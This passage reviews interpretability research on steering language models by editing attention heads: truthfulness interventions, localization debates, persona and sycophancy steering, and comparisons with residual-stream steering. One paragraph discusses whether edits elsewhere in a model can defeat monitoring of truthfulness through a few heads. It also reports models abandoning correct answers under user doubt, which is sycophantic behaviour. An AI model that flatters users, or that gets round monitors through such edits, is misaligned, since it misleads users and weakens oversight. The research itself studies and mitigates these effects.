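4. While the model generates an answer, add ασθ to the head's values at every token, where α sets the strength.

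The probe on the best head was right 83.3% of the time, while probes on many other heads did no better than chance. After trying different settings, the team chose 48 heads. On Alpaca, a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions, the main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. It includes informativeness because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". Stronger interventions produced more such replies.

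These results are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2023, the original Llama model scored higher with example questions and answers in its prompt (49.5%) than with steering (43.5%). But the choice of heads seemed to matter. In a separate comparison, steering every head raised the Llama model's score from 30.5% to only 35.4%, while steering the selected heads raised it to 42.3%.

### The best edit at a random place

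Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment on Alpaca with the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. They compared these with 16 heads drawn at random, repeating the draw 16 times. With Li's vectors, the chosen heads did much better than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

Wang and Veitch suspected that this comparison was unfair because the same activations determine both which heads to edit and what to add to them. If a head's probe does badly, the difference between its two averages may be mostly noise. A better vector for that head might exist, but Li's method wouldn't find it. A fair test should compare the best possible edit at each location.

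To find good edits, they paired the true and false answers to each question and used IPO, an existing method for training models on preferences. Let π₀ be the original model's probability of an answer and π the edited model's. For a question with true answer *y*⁺ and false answer *y*⁻, define

gap = log[π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)] − log[π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)]

Training minimizes the average of (gap − 1/(2τ))², where τ is a constant. The edited model therefore learns to favour true answers more than the original did, but only by a set margin, which helps limit other changes.

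The edit itself is a rank-one change to a layer's output matrix W:

W′ = W + (W**b**)**a**ᵀ

If **o** is the stacked output of the layer's 32 heads, this adds (**a** · **o**)W**b** to the residual stream. The vector **b** has 128 entries for each head, and Wang and Veitch set them to zero for every head outside the chosen set, so the edit can write only in directions that the chosen heads can write in. Li's edit has the same form, but in Wang and Veitch's edit training finds the direction, and the strength **a** · **o** varies from token to token.

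To estimate an upper limit, they applied the rank-one edit to the attention output weights throughout the model. This gave a nearly perfect balance of truthful and informative answers, far better than Li's method. Editing only the 16 chosen heads worked about as well, but in many cases editing 16 random heads did too, including sets that had looked useless with Li's vectors.

Editing sixteen heads might give training too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also picked 24 single heads at random and optimized an edit for each. Five of these edits were as effective as the unrestricted edit, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 213 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well, but with only 24 heads sampled, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70 to 430.

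### Why a successful edit says little about location

A result supports a claim only when it would be less likely if the claim were false. If about one head in five allows a fully effective edit, a success at one head narrows the candidates for a unique "truthfulness head" only from 1,024 to about 213. Success at a set of 16 heads is even weaker evidence, because random sets often succeed too.

A head with no prior role in truthfulness could still control it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model becomes more truthful when its residual stream moves along some unit vector **d**. A head can write in only 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. If these are oriented at random relative to **d**, the part of **d** that lies in them has a length of about √(128/4096) = 0.18. To push the stream by 1 along **d**, the head therefore has to write a vector of length 5.7, most of which has nothing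 to do with **d**. Training can search for an edit whose irrelevant part does little harm, which subtracting two averages can't do.

The optimized edits are also less local than they seem. Wang and Veitch confined **b** to the chosen heads but let **a** read every head in the layer. A single-head edit therefore has 128 trainable numbers that determine what it writes and 4,096 that determine when it writes. Fewer heads might pass if the edit could read only from the head it writes through. The original claim about location remains unsupported, because the chosen heads had the same freedom and were no better than many random ones.

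The chosen heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it generates, though they don't consider this rigorous evidence. A model can rank a true answer above a false one and still generate a different false answer.

The experiment covers one 7B model and one behaviour. TruthfulQA performance may be unusually easy to influence from many places in the model, because a general shift towards scepticism would correct many misconceptions. It would probably be harder to make a model copy a name from earlier in a text this way, because the edit adds a fixed direction and the name changes with the text. Still, this one counterexample shows that a successful edit doesn't by itself establish where a behaviour is located.

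Wang and Veitch also argue that the result rules out monitoring truthfulness through a small set of heads, because changes elsewhere can alter the behaviour. This is a good reason to recheck a monitor after someone edits or retrains the model, but not to expect it to fail in an unchanged model, where it needs only a signal that tracks the behaviour.

### Locating facts and editing them

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found that locating a stored fact does not show which layer is best to edit, although they studied MLP layers and not heads. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they located facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations in a few layers at a time, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. For example, the model gave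 "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 as the city of the Space Needle, but only 0.001 after noise was added to the name. If restoring certain layers raises that probability again, those layers presumably carry the fact.

The researchers then used ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix, to replace 652 facts with false ones. Edits did not work better in layers with a larger tracing effect, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. In layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

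The low correlation is less surprising given how well the edits worked. The average success score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But if an edit succeeds in almost any layer, its success doesn't show which layer stored the fact, so the practical lesson is the same as Wang and Veitch's. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, tracing results and edit success were related. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

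### Turning a concept up or down

A more constrained edit can give better evidence about what heads already do. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) take a vector that represents a concept, such as a direction from a sparse autoencoder, and compare it with every head's output on text about that concept. They keep the 3 to 10 heads with the highest cosine similarity and multiply those heads' outputs by a single number *s*. Setting *s* = 1 leaves the model unchanged, *s* = 0 removes the heads' contribution, and *s* = −1 reverses its sign.

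For French, they found five heads among the 208 in Gemma 2 2B. Setting *s* = −1 reduced the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the sparse autoencoder's French direction reduced the share to 3.98% at best, after a long search for the right strength.

Scaling can't make a head write something new, so this result is fairly good evidence that the five heads normally help to produce French. It doesn't show that this is all they do. When the researchers reversed the heads for "San Francisco", the model listed New York City and London among the cities of California, so the intervention affected more than one city.

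The results for reasoning are weaker. Amplifying five heads by a factor of 1.4 raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics from 84.6% to 85.4%. That gain is smaller than the expected standard error, which is about one point for a test of some 1,300 questions. Gemma 7B improved from 54.4% to 56.7%. Changes on tests of coding and common sense were mostly small. The main experiments don't compare the selected heads with random ones.

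### A handle instead of a location

An engineer could accept all these objections and still edit heads. To reduce false answers, they may need only a selective, reversible edit that takes little compute, whether or not truthfulness is located where they make the edit. Li's intervention suits this purpose well because it adds a constant vector to each layer, which a developer can store as a bias term with almost no extra compute and delete later. On this view, it is even an advantage that many heads would work.

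Steering the residual stream, however, takes just as little compute and is just as reversible. It can also do anything that this kind of head steering can do, since a vector added to a head ends up in the stream. Choosing heads only limits the available directions, which helps if it excludes directions along which the two sets of examples differ by accident, such as the length or tone of the answers. The argument for heads therefore depends on whether steering them does less damage elsewhere for the same change in the target behaviour, and keeps working on new kinds of text.

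To test this, researchers should tune each method equally well, match the methods by the size of the intended change, and then compare side effects. They should also compare against two baselines: intervening on randomly chosen heads and putting a plain instruction in the prompt. No study described below does all of this.

### Comparisons with residual-stream steering

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for selectivity. The researchers steered two models towards and away from six personas, including humorous, sycophantic and evil. In each model, three heads in one layer contributed most to all six. The researchers compared steering those heads with steering the residual stream, and measured how much of a trait they could produce or suppress while keeping the text coherent. Steering the heads gave the best results in 11 of 12 cases for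 Qwen2.5 7B and 9 of 12 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's three exceptions all involved strengthening an undesirable persona.

In their study, MMLU scores changed by less than half a point for most personas even when residual-stream steering had made the model's text incoherent, so stable MMLU scores are not enough to show that a method is harmless. In two larger models, the style heads were spread over several layers, so three heads in one layer may not be enough in general.

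Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tried to stop two small models from abandoning correct answers when a user expressed doubt. A probe on the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B detected this behaviour with 99.6% accuracy. Steering heads reduced the behaviour, but steering along a residual-stream probe's direction didn't. The researchers searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength, which may have given the head method an advantage. Adding random directions to heads in Llama 3.2 3B also lowered the rate from 51.7% to 42.7%, so part of the improvement in that model may not depend on the direction.

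*LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) chose heads by how well a few words related to the target, such as insults for toxicity, could account for what each head writes. It then steered 32 to 49 heads using only the directions for those words. This beat steering every layer of the residual stream in eight of nine combinations of model and task, but it usually reduced fluency more. In DeepSeek 7B, head steering lowered a sycophancy score much further than residual-stream steering did, but it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.7 to 20.4, while residual-stream steering raised it to 11.4. A weaker head edit might have kept much of the benefit with less damage, so the final scores alone don't show which method is more selective.

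*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Li's method on a wider range of tasks. One task was to steer a model to obey a constraint, such as writing in lowercase, without any instruction in the prompt. The probes were useless for choosing heads in this task. For the lowercase constraint, 745 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3 8B had perfect probe accuracy, so the choice of 48 depended on how the software broke ties.

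The table gives some results from these four studies. For residual-stream steering, it shows the result for the best version tested, or the range of results where several versions did about equally well.

| Measure | Better if | No steering | Residual stream | Chosen heads | Instruction in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour with coherent text, Qwen2.5 7B (Izawa and colleagues) | Higher | – | 29.6 | 60.7 | – |
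| Hallucination persona with coherent text, Llama 3.1 8B (Izawa and colleagues) | Higher | – | 56.3 | 38.5 | – |
| Correct answers abandoned, Llama 3.2 3B (Genadi and colleagues) | Lower | 51.7% | 44.2% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Correct answers abandoned, Gemma 3 4B (Genadi and colleagues) | Lower | 40.7% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Sycophancy score, DeepSeek 7B (Tallini and colleagues) | Lower | 57.0 | 41.5 | 14.9 | – |
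| Sycophancy score, Llama 8B (Tallini and colleagues) | Lower | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.8 | – |
| Constraints obeyed, Qwen3 8B (Cai and colleagues) | Higher | 3.2% | 38.0–39.3% | 3.2% | 95.6% |

Steering through chosen heads often works better than the alternative, but not reliably enough to be the default. When a developer can state a constraint in words, prompting works far better than either kind of steering.

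### Choosing heads by what they write

Much of the disagreement between these studies seems to come from how they chose the heads. Li's method uses probes, which can select heads that have little effect on the output. When Tallini's team tested Li's method, steering the probe-chosen heads beat residual-stream steering in only five of nine cases. In two of the three models, steering those heads made the model more toxic than it was without steering.

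Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, found an even larger failure in mathematics. They used Li's method to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards the activations that preceded correct answers, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 40.8% to 23.6%. They then kept the same kind of direction but chose heads by a different score:

score = **u** · (W_O σθ)

where **u** is the direction in the residual stream that favours first words typical of correct answers over those typical of wrong ones. A head scores highly if the planned edit would make a promising first word more likely. With these heads, accuracy on grade-school problems rose by an average of 16 points across three models, and the same edit helped on two other sets of problems without further fitting. Random heads gave no reliable benefit.

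The edit makes a fairly simple change. The prompt asked for a short answer without an explanation, and the promising first word was often "To", as in "To find the total", after which the model worked through the problem in a few lines. The heads are therefore useful for controlling whether the model works through a problem, but this isn't evidence that reasoning takes place in them. Asking the model to reason step by step generally gave slightly higher accuracy but longer answers.

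Other studies compare chosen heads with random ones. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) chose heads by their direct effect on the output, to control which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. Steering a random half of all heads worked much worse and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, steering random heads didn't reproduce the gains in judging spatial relations, and the side effects on other questions depended on which heads were steered. In *ChainSearch* (2026), by contrast, heads chosen by how far their average activations separated two kinds of example had no consistent advantage over random heads on 512 test problems.

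Wang and Veitch's objection also applies to controls like these, because a random head may do badly only because it lacks a good vector. If the rough calculation about directions is right, optimized edits at random heads could match the intended effect but would have to write more irrelevant material. Researchers could check this by optimizing edits at both chosen and random heads, matching the size of their intended effects, and comparing how coherent the text is on unrelated prompts.
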